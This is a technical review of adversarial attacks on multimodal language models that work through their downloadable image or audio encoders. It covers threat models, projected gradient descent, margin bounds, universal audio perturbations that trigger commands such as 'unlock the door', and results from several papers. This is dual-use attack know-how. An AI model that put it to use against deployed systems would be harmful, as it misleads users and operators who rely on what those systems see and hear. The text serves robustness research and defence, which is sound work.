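# Targeted attacks on language models through a multimodal encoder, without access to the language model

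## How multimodal models are assembled and what an attacker can reach

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Most such models consist of separately trained parts, and the part that processes the picture, the image encoder, is often free to download. Anyone who has the encoder can compute a small change to a picture that alters what the whole model writes about it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) applies this attack to a photograph of a military tank. The attack changes each pixel by at most 5% of its range, about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the picture still looks like the same tank. Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model from IBM, described the original as "a military tank" and the altered copy as "an ambulance".

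Zini and colleagues computed the change using only the encoder, without the language model. They adjusted the pixels until the encoder's output for the tank came close to its output for another picture. The tank is a hand-picked example, and on this model the method failed for more than half of the random image pairs they tried. They also judged for themselves that nobody would notice the change, without testing it on viewers.

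### From a picture to a sentence

Many image encoders follow the pattern of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on pictures paired with their captions. Such an encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then mixes information between the vectors and outputs a sequence of vectors, the picture's hidden representation. Training pulls pictures with similar captions towards similar vectors, so the representation mostly records what a caption would mention.

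A language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because its own input vectors represent pieces of words. A small network, the projector, maps the encoder's vectors into the space that the language model reads. The language model, called "downstream" because it comes after the encoder, receives the projected vectors together with those of the text prompt and writes its answer one word-piece at a time. With $x$ for the picture, $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector and $F$ for the language model, the whole path is

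$$h = E(x), \qquad \text{answer} = F(P(h), \text{prompt}).$$

The pixels go no further than $E$. Designs differ in how they join the two streams. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), describes a range from placing the vectors side by side to using attention layers in which one stream guides the processing of the other.

### From a sound to a sentence

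Audio needs one more step before it reaches the encoder. A recording is a waveform, a sequence of numbers that give the air pressure at successive instants. A fixed formula with no trained parameters converts it into a log-Mel spectrogram, a table with one row for each short slice of time and one column for each frequency band, whose entries give the loudness on a logarithmic scale. The encoder takes this table as input. Many audio models use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model. Its output is again a sequence of vectors, ordered in time, which the language model receives along with the text prompt.

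Converting audio to a spectrogram does not protect the encoder, because an attacker can work backward through both the encoder and the spectrogram. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) do this to compute how each sample of the waveform affects the encoder's output, which lets them find a change to the sound itself.

Some voice systems instead transcribe the speech first and give the language model plain text. An attacker on such a system only needs to corrupt the transcript, which is an older problem in speech recognition. In the systems this report covers, the encoder's vectors go straight to the language model, so there is no transcript to check for errors.

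### Why so many systems share an encoder

Developers reuse public encoders mainly because training their own takes so much data and computation. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports that training InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier from Google, took about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors. Starting from a public face-recognition network, Wang and colleagues needed only ten pictures per person to recognise 65 new faces with 93% accuracy. The same network trained from scratch on those pictures did little better than guessing. Developers of multimodal models face the same trade-off at a larger scale, and a public encoder trained on captions or speech already produces vectors that relate to language.

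As a result, Ziv and colleagues point out, many deployed systems pair an open encoder such as Whisper's with a language model, safety training and system prompt that the developer keeps secret. The open part is also the small part. Zini and colleagues counted parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network, in four open vision-language models:

| Model | All parameters | Encoder | Encoder's share |
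|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (Alibaba) | 3.7 billion | 670 million | 18% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B (IBM) | 3 billion | 442 million | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (Microsoft) | 4.1 billion | 424 million | 10% |
| FastVLM-7B (Apple) | 7.8 billion | 125 million | 1.6% |

The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen has the same encoder as the small one, so the encoder's share of the parameters falls to 0.9%. These percentages indicate how much computation an attack takes, not how much the encoder matters to the answer, since everything the language model receives about the picture comes through it. On a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, Zini and colleagues used 44% to 47% of the memory to attack through the whole of Qwen2.5-VL or Granite-Vision, and 13% to 16% with the encoder alone. For Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes, while the encoder-only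 version took about 100 seconds.

### What counts as an attack, and as a success

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, usually in a way that people overlook. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the most that any pixel or audio sample may change. Researchers use this limit because it is easy to compute with, but it only roughly tracks how visible a change is. Two studies with the same $\epsilon$ may therefore produce changes that are not equally easy to see. Wang and colleagues abandoned a different limit, on the total squared change, because it left "tattoo-like" patterns on faces. They replaced it with a measure of structural similarity that fits human perception better.

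An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce the output the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are far harder, and on the four models above, Zini and colleagues succeeded in at least 93% of untargeted attempts but in 2% to 47% of targeted ones, depending on the model and the budget. Most attacks compute a new change for each input, but a universal perturbation is a single change meant to work on many inputs, such as the noise pattern that Ziv and colleagues add to any recording.

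The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's criterion. Criteria vary widely when the output is free text, so the same rate can mean different things in different studies. Zini and colleagues had a second language model decide whether the new description meant the same as the target's. Ziv and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the output repeated the target command word for word, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing.

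### How an attacker finds the change

The standard method is projected gradient descent, for which later papers usually cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. It needs a loss, a number that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. In a targeted encoder-only attack the loss is the distance between the encoder's output for the altered input and its output for the target input. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The method moves each pixel a small step the other way, then checks the budget and returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted value. It repeats this many times. In symbols, with $\delta$ for the change so far, $\gamma$ for the step size and $L$ for the loss:

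$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \gamma \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\delta))\big)$$

Here $\nabla_\delta L$ is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the "projection" in the method's name, which brings the change to each pixel back within the budget. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.05. If a step would move it to 0.47, the projection sets it to 0.45. An untargeted attack runs the same loop in the opposite direction to push the output away from that of the original picture. Studies vary the step but keep the projection. Ziv and colleagues, for example, use Adam, a general-purpose optimiser, instead of the plain sign.

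"Distance" also has more than one meaning in these papers. Zini and colleagues take the mean squared difference between the two sets of numbers. Ziv and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

For $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$, the top of the fraction is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$, which means they point in almost the same direction. For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$, the similarity is 0 because the vectors are at a right angle. For $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$, it is exactly 1, the maximum, although the second vector is twice as long and the mean squared difference is 12.5. An attack can therefore reach the maximum similarity while the mean squared difference is still large. Real encoder vectors have hundreds or thousands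 of entries, and two unrelated pictures can score well above 0, so a reported similarity is hard to interpret without the score for unrelated pairs.

### Four levels of access

Projected gradient descent needs gradients, and an attacker can compute them only through a network whose weights they have. The possible attacks therefore depend on which parts of the victim system the attacker can access.

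| What the attacker has | What it allows | Usual label in papers | Plainer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Gradients from the written answer back to the input | White-box | Full access |
| The victim's encoder, without its language model | Gradients from the hidden representation back to the input | Gray-box; sometimes white-box | Known-encoder setting |
| Only surrogates, meaning other models that are available | An attack computed on the surrogates, in the hope that it transfers to the victim | Black-box | Unknown-encoder setting |
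| Replies of the finished system to chosen inputs | Trial and error, or estimates of the gradient from many replies | Black-box | Query access |

Papers use the usual labels for attacker access inconsistently. Zini and colleagues call their attack "white-box" because they have full access to the encoder, while Ziv and colleagues call the same kind of access "gray-box". Wang and colleagues describe their victims as "black-box" although they assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the early layers. Jain and colleagues use "black-box" both for attacks that send queries and for attacks that transfer from surrogates, though a limit on the number of queries stops only the first kind. Their survey counts 36 of 65 studies as black-box and only 4 as gray-box, but because the labels are so loose, the 4 is a poor guide to how many attacks use an encoder alone. The terms in the last column avoid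 this problem. Separately, "encoder-only attack" means that the attacker computed the change from an encoder's hidden representations, whether that encoder was the victim's or a surrogate.

*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) compared several levels of attacker access on classifiers that sort captioned images into two classes. Attacks with full access overturned 98% of correct answers. Attacks using a public feature extractor overturned 45%, and those using standard public classifiers as surrogates overturned 12% to 17%, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise. The ordering is unsurprising, but the percentages do not carry over to models that write free text, because with two classes any wrong answer is also the answer the attacker wanted.

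A downloaded encoder may also differ from the one inside the victim, since the victim's developer can train their copy further. Wang and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded in 92.6% of attempts on the face classifier, whose developer had copied every layer but the last and left the copies unchanged. It succeeded in 1.1% of attempts on a flower classifier whose developer had retrained every layer. The two systems also differed in task and architecture, so retraining may not explain the whole gap. Keeping the encoder's source secret is weaker protection than retraining it. In tests on seven classifiers with unchanged copied layers, Wang and colleagues could tell from a handful of queries which public network each one came from.

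### Earlier work on image classifiers

The idea predates multimodal language models, and attacks published before 2023 were mostly on classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs and altered one, changing pixel values by at most 10 steps out of 255, until its hidden representation resembled that of the other. The network they mainly studied then gave the altered picture the other picture's label in 95 of 100 cases, and by their tests the representation looked like that of an ordinary photograph. Other networks misclassified about half of such pictures but seldom with the intended label, an early sign that targeted attacks transfer badly between networks. Wang and colleagues applied the technique to transfer learning, the practice of building a new classifier on a public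 feature extractor, and argued that if two images match perfectly at one layer, the later layers must give them the same result. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, did without a target picture. They generated images that drive a single feature of a public face network to an extreme value, and 88% of these images made a five-person classifier report one of its five people with at least 99% confidence. The attacker could not choose which person, and the images did not have to resemble anything. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, knew the feature extractor but not even the number of labels, and raised a classifier's error rate from 22% to 66%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44%, so about half of the damage needed no knowledge of the extractor.

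## What follows mathematically from controlling the encoder

Wang and colleagues argue that a perfect match at one layer determines the output of every later layer. The same argument applies when the later layers are a language model. Real attacks seldom match perfectly, so most of the mathematics concerns what a near match guarantees. Derivations below without a cited source are this report's own, and the numbers in the examples are made up.

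### Two inputs with the same representation

Write the whole system as $g(E(x), p)$. Here $E$ is the encoder, and $p$ is all the text that the language model receives, including the developer's hidden system prompt. Everything after the encoder, meaning the projector and the language model together, is $g$, and its value is a probability distribution over possible answers. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture $x$ into $x'$ so that $E(x') = E(t)$, where $t$ is the target picture. Then

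$$g(E(x'), p) = g(E(t), p) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } g.$$

The equation holds because $g$ receives the same numbers both times. It holds for every $g$, so changing $g$ with a larger language model or more safety training cannot separate $x'$ from $t$. Language models usually sample words according to the probabilities, so a run on $x'$ and a run on $t$ may produce different sentences, but so may two runs on $t$.

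Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, split a system in the same way, into an encoder and a "downstream task". They attacked encoders that map pictures, sounds and text into one shared space. Without knowing the task in advance, they altered inputs in ways that misled image generation, text generation, classification and audio retrieval. The target was often in a different medium from the altered input. An attacker can alter a picture so that the encoder maps it close to the vector of a chosen sentence, even if the application accepts no text, such as one that describes pictures aloud.

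The equation also limits the attacker to answers that the model would give if someone submitted the target input openly. The attacker chooses which input the model seems to have received, but the deployer's prompt still shapes what the model does with it. If the target is an image of an ambulance and the prompt asks for the vehicle's colour, the model gives the ambulance's colour. If the target is a recording of "unlock the door", one of the commands that Ziv and colleagues used, a transcription service writes down those words, and an assistant that requires a PIN before opening anything still asks for it.

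The attacker gains disguise, because a person who checks the picture sees $x$ while the model responds to $t$. This helps little if the attacker is alone with a chatbot and could upload the target itself. It matters when the content comes from a third party, as with the web pages, emails and shared databases that Zhang and colleagues consider.

### How close is close enough

An attacker probably cannot match the encoder's output exactly for most targets. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, which is 338,688 colour values. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) describes its language model as reading 576 vectors per picture. Each vector has 1,024 entries, for a total of 589,824 numbers, so the attacker has more numbers to match than to adjust. This count does not prove that an exact match is impossible, but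 there is usually no reason to expect a second picture to match a given target in every entry.

So let $r$ be the distance that remains between $E(x')$ and $E(t)$. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Suppose that no logit changes by more than $K$ times the distance $r$, and that for the target $t$ the top token leads the runner-up by $m$. In the worst case the top token's logit falls by $Kr$ and the runner-up's rises by $Kr$, which shrinks the lead by $2Kr$. The top token therefore stays on top whenever

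$$2Kr < m.$$

Suppose $K = 0.5$ and $m = 3$. With $r = 2$, the lead can shrink by at most 2, so the altered picture is guaranteed to get the same top token as the target. With $r = 4$, the lead could shrink by 4, which is more than $m$, so the match is no longer guaranteed. The attack may still work at that distance, because the inequality is only a sufficient condition. The lead shrinks by the full 4 only if two logits move by the maximum amount in opposite directions.

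The condition has to hold at every token of the answer. If the leads along a ten-token caption are mostly above 3 but one is 0.4, the whole caption is guaranteed only for $r$ below 0.4. A narrow lead often means that two wordings fit about equally well, so an attack may well miss the target's exact words but still convey its meaning. This is one reason to expect lower success rates under word-for-word criteria than under criteria based on meaning.

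The condition also assumes that the model always picks the most likely token. If it samples instead, any token's probability can change by a factor of up to $e^{2Kr}$, or about 7.4 when $K = 0.5$ and $r = 2$.

The condition's weak point is $K$. For a network with billions of parameters, a value that provably covers every prompt is likely to be too large for the condition to be useful, and a value estimated from examples may not cover every prompt. The condition therefore explains why near matches tend to work but cannot guarantee that a particular one will. Zhang and colleagues make a related complaint about earlier work on visual chatbots, which scored attacks by how close the altered picture's vector came to the target's. They count an attack as successful only if the downstream output also matches the target.

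Defenders meet the same difficulty from the other side, since they want a picture's representation to stay close to where it was before the attack. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, prove a guarantee of this kind. They add random noise to many copies of the input and average the encoder's outputs. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise and $\epsilon$ the total Euclidean length of the attacker's change (here a limit on all pixels together, unlike the per-pixel budget). Let $S$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the representation survives the noise alone, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Then the cosine similarity between the attacked and the clean representation is at least

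$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

provided that $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ exceeds $\epsilon/\sigma$. For $S = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ the bound comes to about 0.75.

Whether 0.75 is enough depends on how the next step uses the representation. Xia and colleagues work this out for a system that picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's, where the answer again depends on a margin. If the best caption has similarity 0.30 to the picture, the runner-up has 0.25, and the two captions have similarity 0.5 to each other, then by their formula the choice is safe only if the attacked representation keeps a similarity above $\sqrt{1 - 0.05^2/(2 \times 0.5)}$, or about 0.999. A certified 0.75 is far too low for that. They can compute the requirement for simple final steps like this one, but they have no such formula for a language model,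 so their theorem does not guarantee anything about the text it writes.

### Direction without length

Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so a cosine distance of zero means only that $E(x') = c\,E(t)$ for some positive number $c$. The distance $r$ between the two embeddings is then $|c - 1|$ times the length of $E(t)$. If that length is 10 and $c = 1.5$, then $r = 5$. With $K = 0.5$ and $m = 3$, the margin condition fails even though the attacker's loss has reached its minimum.

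The leftover distance disappears if the encoder or the first step after it rescales every vector to a standard length. Otherwise, it reaches the language model. Ziv and colleagues' loss compares direction separately for each time slice, so each slice can have its own error in length.

Small errors also add up over a sequence. If each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 vectors is off by 0.5, the total distance is $\sqrt{576} \times 0.5 = 12$. The average similarity per vector can therefore be high even when the $r$ in the margin condition is large.

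### Why small changes are enough

Suppose one feature inside an encoder adds up 10,000 input values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every other input by 0.02. Each change raises the feature by $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$, so together they raise it by 2. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, each change is about 5 steps.

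Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Its typical effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs and comes to $100 \times 0.0002 = 0.02$, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. This is consistent with a control experiment by Ziv and colleagues, in which random noise with the same perturbation budget as the attack never triggered a target command.

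*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed this explanation for linear models and argued that it accounts for much of the weakness of neural networks. Real encoders are not linear, but the gradient gives a good linear approximation for small changes, and the sign step in projected gradient descent sets the direction of each change exactly as above.

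*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the explanation, arguing that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, regardless of the number of pixels. In its toy problem, the images depend on only two numbers, and many straight lines separate the two classes perfectly. The lines that pass close to the images are less robust than the others.

A shift of 2 in a feature is small if ordinary pictures of tanks and ambulances differ by 20 on that feature. But the number of input values still matters, because it determines how far a fixed change per pixel can move the feature. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) combines both points for linear classifiers with weights $w$. A small change to the input $x$ is enough to change its classification when $|w \cdot x|$ is much smaller than the norm of $w$. If $w$ is randomly oriented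 and $x$ has a moderate norm, this condition becomes likely as the number of input values grows.

Neither account covers how easily an attacker can reach a chosen target. A targeted attack has to move thousands of features to particular values at once, and a pixel change that brings one feature closer to its value may push another further away. An untargeted attack can move the features in whichever direction is easiest.

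### One change for many inputs

The universal perturbation of Ziv and colleagues needs a further explanation, because the linear picture cannot supply it. Suppose the encoder were exactly linear, $E(x) = Ax + b$, and add the same change $d$ to two different inputs:

$$E(x_1 + d) - E(x_2 + d) = A(x_1 - x_2).$$

The distance between the two representations does not depend on the change $d$. If they were 10 apart before the attack, they are still 10 apart after it, so at least one of them is 5 or more away from any given target. No fixed change can bring both close to the same point, so a universal perturbation that matches one target representation relies on non-linearity in the encoder or in the processing before it.

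Linearity only prevents an attacker from making the representations coincide. The attacker can still shift every input's representation by the same amount $Ad$, which may be enough for an untargeted attack. Also, $g$ could give the same answer for two representations that are far apart, as a classifier does for different pictures of cats.

Adding the same number to two different inputs can make a non-linear step give the same output for both. Many networks, for example, have a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the inputs to that step are 1 and 3, adding $-4$ to both gives $-3$ and $-1$, and the step turns both into 0.

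Audio models have another non-linear step before the encoder, the logarithm in the log-Mel spectrogram. Because of it, noise overwrites quiet passages much more easily than loud ones. Two quiet sounds with power 1 and 10 differ by 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If noise of power 100 is added to both, and we assume that powers simply add, the difference falls to 0.04. For loud sounds of power 1,000 and 10,000, the same noise reduces the difference only to 0.96. The perturbation that Ziv and colleagues found has much less power than the speech it covers, so most of its effect presumably comes from the encoder's own non-linear layers.

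### What VEAttack proves

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two formal results about encoder-only attacks on vision-language models. The attack is untargeted and makes the encoder's output for the altered picture as dissimilar as possible from its output for the original. The results are meant to show that the damage reaches the language model.

If the projector is a single matrix $W$, its smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ is the least factor by which it stretches any vector. An attack that changes the encoder's output by a total of $\Delta$ therefore changes the language model's input by at least $\sigma_{\min}\Delta$. Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so an encoder change of size 10 would change the language model's input by at least about 5.97. A positive value is plausible because the projector maps vectors of 1,024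 entries to vectors of 4,096 and can therefore preserve all the information in its input.

The proof is correct for a linear projector, but Li and colleagues describe the one in LLaVA-1.5 as a two-layer network. Such networks normally have a non-linear step between the layers, which can shrink differences, and the singular value of one matrix does not bound the whole network. The theorem also shows only that the language model's input changes, not that its answer does. A targeted attack needs an upper bound instead, to ensure that a small remaining distance stays small. For a linear projector, that bound depends on the largest singular value.

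The second result concerns which of the encoder's vectors to attack. CLIP outputs one vector for each square of the picture, called a patch token, and one vector that summarises the whole picture, called the class token. CLIP uses the class token to compare pictures with captions, and some earlier attacks targeted it. LLaVA-1.5 discards the class token and uses only the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token affects the answer only if it also happens to change the patch tokens.

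Mei and colleagues bound how much an attack on the class token also changes the patch tokens. The combined change in the patch tokens is at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times the change in the class token, where $n$ is the number of patches. This is because the class token draws on all the patches about equally, with a weight of about $1/n$ each. The attack works back to the patches through those weights, so each patch receives about $1/n$ of the change, and $n$ changes of that size have a combined Euclidean length of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 256 patches, the bound is $3/16$, or about 0.19. This is consistent with their tests, in which attacking the patch tokens alone did more damage than attacking the class token.

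Mei and colleagues make strong assumptions. They analyse a single attention layer and assume that changes pass through all the earlier layers without growing or shrinking, that attention is spread almost evenly over the patches, and that an attacker can move the patch tokens as far as the class token. The 3 in the numerator comes from $2s + s^2$ with $s = 1$, where $s$ is the norm of one of the layer's weight matrices. They measured $s = 1.23$, which gives 3.97, so the bound should be nearer $4/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.25 for 256 patches. The conclusion still holds with that correction. Uneven attention would be a more serious problem, because a class token that draws mainly on a few patches passes a much larger share of the change back to them.

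A better reason to target the patch tokens is that the class token leaves out some information about the picture. Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that reads only the class token and tested it on pairs of pictures that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another. On one set, it matched both pictures in a pair to the right captions 8.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the ordinary version trained in the same way and 25% for guessing.

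Pictures with nearly equal class tokens can therefore still give the language model different inputs. Such pairs occur even without an attacker. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched large collections for visibly different images to which CLIP gives a similarity above 0.95. Li and colleagues point out that this similarity compares only class tokens, and that the missing detail may still be present in the patch tokens. An attacker can match the class token almost perfectly and still be far from meeting the margin condition.

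### Where the argument fails

The equal-representation argument holds only if the input affects the answer solely through the encoder's output. Some systems have a second channel. A document reader may give the language model both a picture of the page and text extracted by a separate program, and a voice assistant may add a transcript. The system is then $g(E(x), c(x), p)$, where $c$ is the other channel, and two inputs with equal $E$ can still differ in $c$. The language model may receive an ambulance from one channel and the word "tank" from the other, and the mathematics does not determine which the answer will follow.

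If a model uses several encoders, the attacker has to match the target in all of them at once. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, can separate images that CLIP encodes almost identically. Tong and colleagues collected such pairs by keeping only those with a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. An attacker who has both encoders can still include both in the loss, so adding a second encoder makes the attack harder but not impossible.

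Many models cut a large picture into tiles, encode each tile separately and often add a reduced copy of the whole picture. The argument still holds if $E$ stands for this whole procedure. However, a match computed for a single pass over the whole picture is no longer enough, because every tile and the reduced copy must match their counterparts. The same applies to resizing or compression before the encoder, and to a system that can zoom in on part of the picture and encode it again.

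Some models have no separate encoder. They multiply the pixels of each small square of the image by one matrix and pass the result straight to the language model. If that matrix keeps all the information in the square, two different images can't have the same representation at that point. An attacker would have to work through the language model's own layers and would need its weights.

The $E$ in the equation is the victim's encoder, which can differ from the public copy. Mei and colleagues found that the encoders in two other vision-language models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, produce vectors in regions far from those of LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder. When encoders differ, a match under one does not imply a match under another, except in special cases such as when the victim's representation is a rotated copy of the surrogate's.

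## Image experiments in which the encoder is known

The attack is easiest when the attacker has an exact copy of the victim's image encoder. Failures then cannot come from a mismatch between two encoders, so these experiments measure how often a near match in the hidden representation produces the text the attacker wanted.

### Two early attacks

Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *I See Dead People*, attacked ViT-GPT2, at the time the most used captioning model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. It joins an image encoder trained on labelled photographs to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Both parts are long out of date, and the study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that an attacker can change a caption without ever running the captioner. With $x$ for the original picture, $x'$ for the altered one and $t$ for the target picture, the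 targeted attack minimises

$$1 - \cos\big(E(x'), E(t)\big) + \lambda \, \|x - x'\|_2$$

while every pixel stays within the budget $\epsilon$. The last term penalises the total size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The untargeted version replaces the first part with $\cos(E(x'), E(x))$.

The test photographs came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 31,800 photographs with five human-written captions each. ViT-GPT2 sometimes described things that were not there, so Lapid and Sipper kept only photographs that it captioned well and drew 1,000 of them at random. They measured the attacks' effect with the CLIP score, which rates how well a caption fits a photograph. At a budget of 0.05, the untargeted attack lowered the average score from 0.273 to 0.166, and the targeted attack lowered it from 0.261 to 0.161.

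Larger budgets did not consistently lower the score further. Lapid and Sipper suggest that heavy changes make a picture look unnatural and the model more cautious. But their scores before the attack, which should not depend on the budget, range from 0.273 to 0.364 in the untargeted runs. With 1,000 pictures per run, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. The runs probably differ in something besides the budget, so the trend is weak evidence of the budget's effect.

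The CLIP score is a bigger problem for the targeted results, because it falls whenever the caption stops fitting the original picture, whether or not it fits the target. Lapid and Sipper write that the model often gave the exact target caption, and they print examples, but they do not report a targeted success rate.

They also sent altered pictures to the copy of ViT-GPT2 that Hugging Face ran on its servers, and got the same captions as on their own machine. They did not know whether Hugging Face had modified the model. The test shows that the attack still worked after the pictures were uploaded to a separate installation, but the encoder was the public one they had used to compute the attack.

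In that study the attacker's target is a picture. In *InstructTA*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) start from a target text instead. They assume that the attacker has the victim's encoder but knows neither the victim's language model nor the question the user will ask. The attack turns the target text into a target picture with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. It then uses GPT-4 to infer a question that the text would answer and to rephrase that question in several ways.

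The guessed questions matter because some models process a picture differently depending on the question. In InstructBLIP, for example, a projector called a Q-Former takes the question and the encoder's vectors and extracts the features relevant to the question. The attack runs the altered picture and the target picture through a public encoder and Q-Former with the guessed questions, and reduces the distance between the two results. A second term in the loss, taken from earlier work, brings the encoder's output for the altered picture closer to a vector for the target text. The attack passes through a projector as well as the encoder, but it uses no gradient from the downstream language model.

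Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of target text and question on six models, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. GPT-4 judged whether the answer described the same things as the target text. Unaltered pictures passed that test at most 4 times in 1,000, so nearly all the successes below are due to the attack.

| Victim | Encoder | InstructTA | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
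| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP, giant | 51.9% | 41.4% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP, giant | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP, giant | 16.4% | 12.8% |
| CogVLM | EVA2-CLIP-E | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, large, 336 pixels | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Otter | CLIP, large | 3.7% | 1.8% |

The first three models have the same encoder, but success falls from 52% to 16% across them. Even a perfect match would only make each model answer as it does for the target picture, and that answer may differ from the target text. For example, MiniGPT-4 may mention things that the text leaves out. The matches were also imperfect, and the three models may differ in how much error they tolerate. For the last three models, only the second term of the loss used the victim's own encoder. The Q-Former part used the first three models' encoder, so those rows mix a known encoder with a surrogate.

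Not knowing the question hindered the attack only slightly. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the questions among the pictures, success on BLIP-2 was 56.1%. But all eleven of their questions ask for a description of the picture, so the result is little evidence about narrow questions, such as the colour of a car. The rewritten questions also added little to the full attack, which reached 50.4% with a single guessed question.

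The image generator's mistakes can weaken the attack. For example, one target text described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes and one man. LLaVA-1.5 then mentioned giraffes but not both people. An October 2026 revision of *InstructTA* still tests these six models from 2023, so this paper too is best read as evidence about older models.

### Untargeted attacks: VEAttack and PA-Attack

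The largest effects in this literature come from untargeted attacks, which are not designed to produce a particular output. VEAttack, whose theory the previous section examined, pushes the encoder's patch tokens away from their original values. Mei and colleagues computed the attack on CLIP's encoder, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, and tested 500 pictures per task. The scores below are averages over OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

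| Task | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 104.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 78.1 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

These percentages are falls in a score, not shares of pictures on which the attack worked. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same picture. After a fall of 94.5%, the captions had almost nothing in common with the human ones, but the attacker had not necessarily obtained any particular caption. The paper's headline figure of 75.7% for visual question answering comes from TextVQA alone, and the fall on VQAv2 was much smaller.

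Part of the difference between tasks comes from guessing. Half of POPE's yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, so random answers score about 50. A fall from 78 to 49 is only 37% of the score, but it removes nearly everything the models had gained from the picture. Mei and colleagues offer another explanation, that models rely more on the question and less on the picture when they answer questions than when they write captions. They measured an average attention weight from the output words to the prompt of 0.47 for VQAv2 and 0.35 for captions. The weight on the picture was 0.08 for VQAv2 and 0.10 for captions, a small difference that is weak support for their explanation.

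Attacking only the encoder did nearly as much damage as attacking with full access to the model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VEAttack lowered the caption score from 115.5 to 7.1. The best attack with full access lowered it to 3.1, but took an estimated five times as much computing time. Full access helped more on TextVQA, where it reduced accuracy to zero, compared with 10.1% under VEAttack. But an attack computed through the whole model is less effective on tasks other than the one it was computed for. Pictures altered by one such method to spoil answers on VQAv2 still got a caption score of 58.5. VEAttack uses the same altered picture for every task, because computing it doesn't require a question or a caption.

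*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends this method. It averages the encoder's outputs over groups of similar pictures and pushes the altered picture's output towards the average that least resembles the original's. It also gives more weight to the patches that receive the most attention inside the encoder, and updates those weights partway through. The attack is still untargeted, because it only has to lower the score, not make the model describe something in the chosen group.

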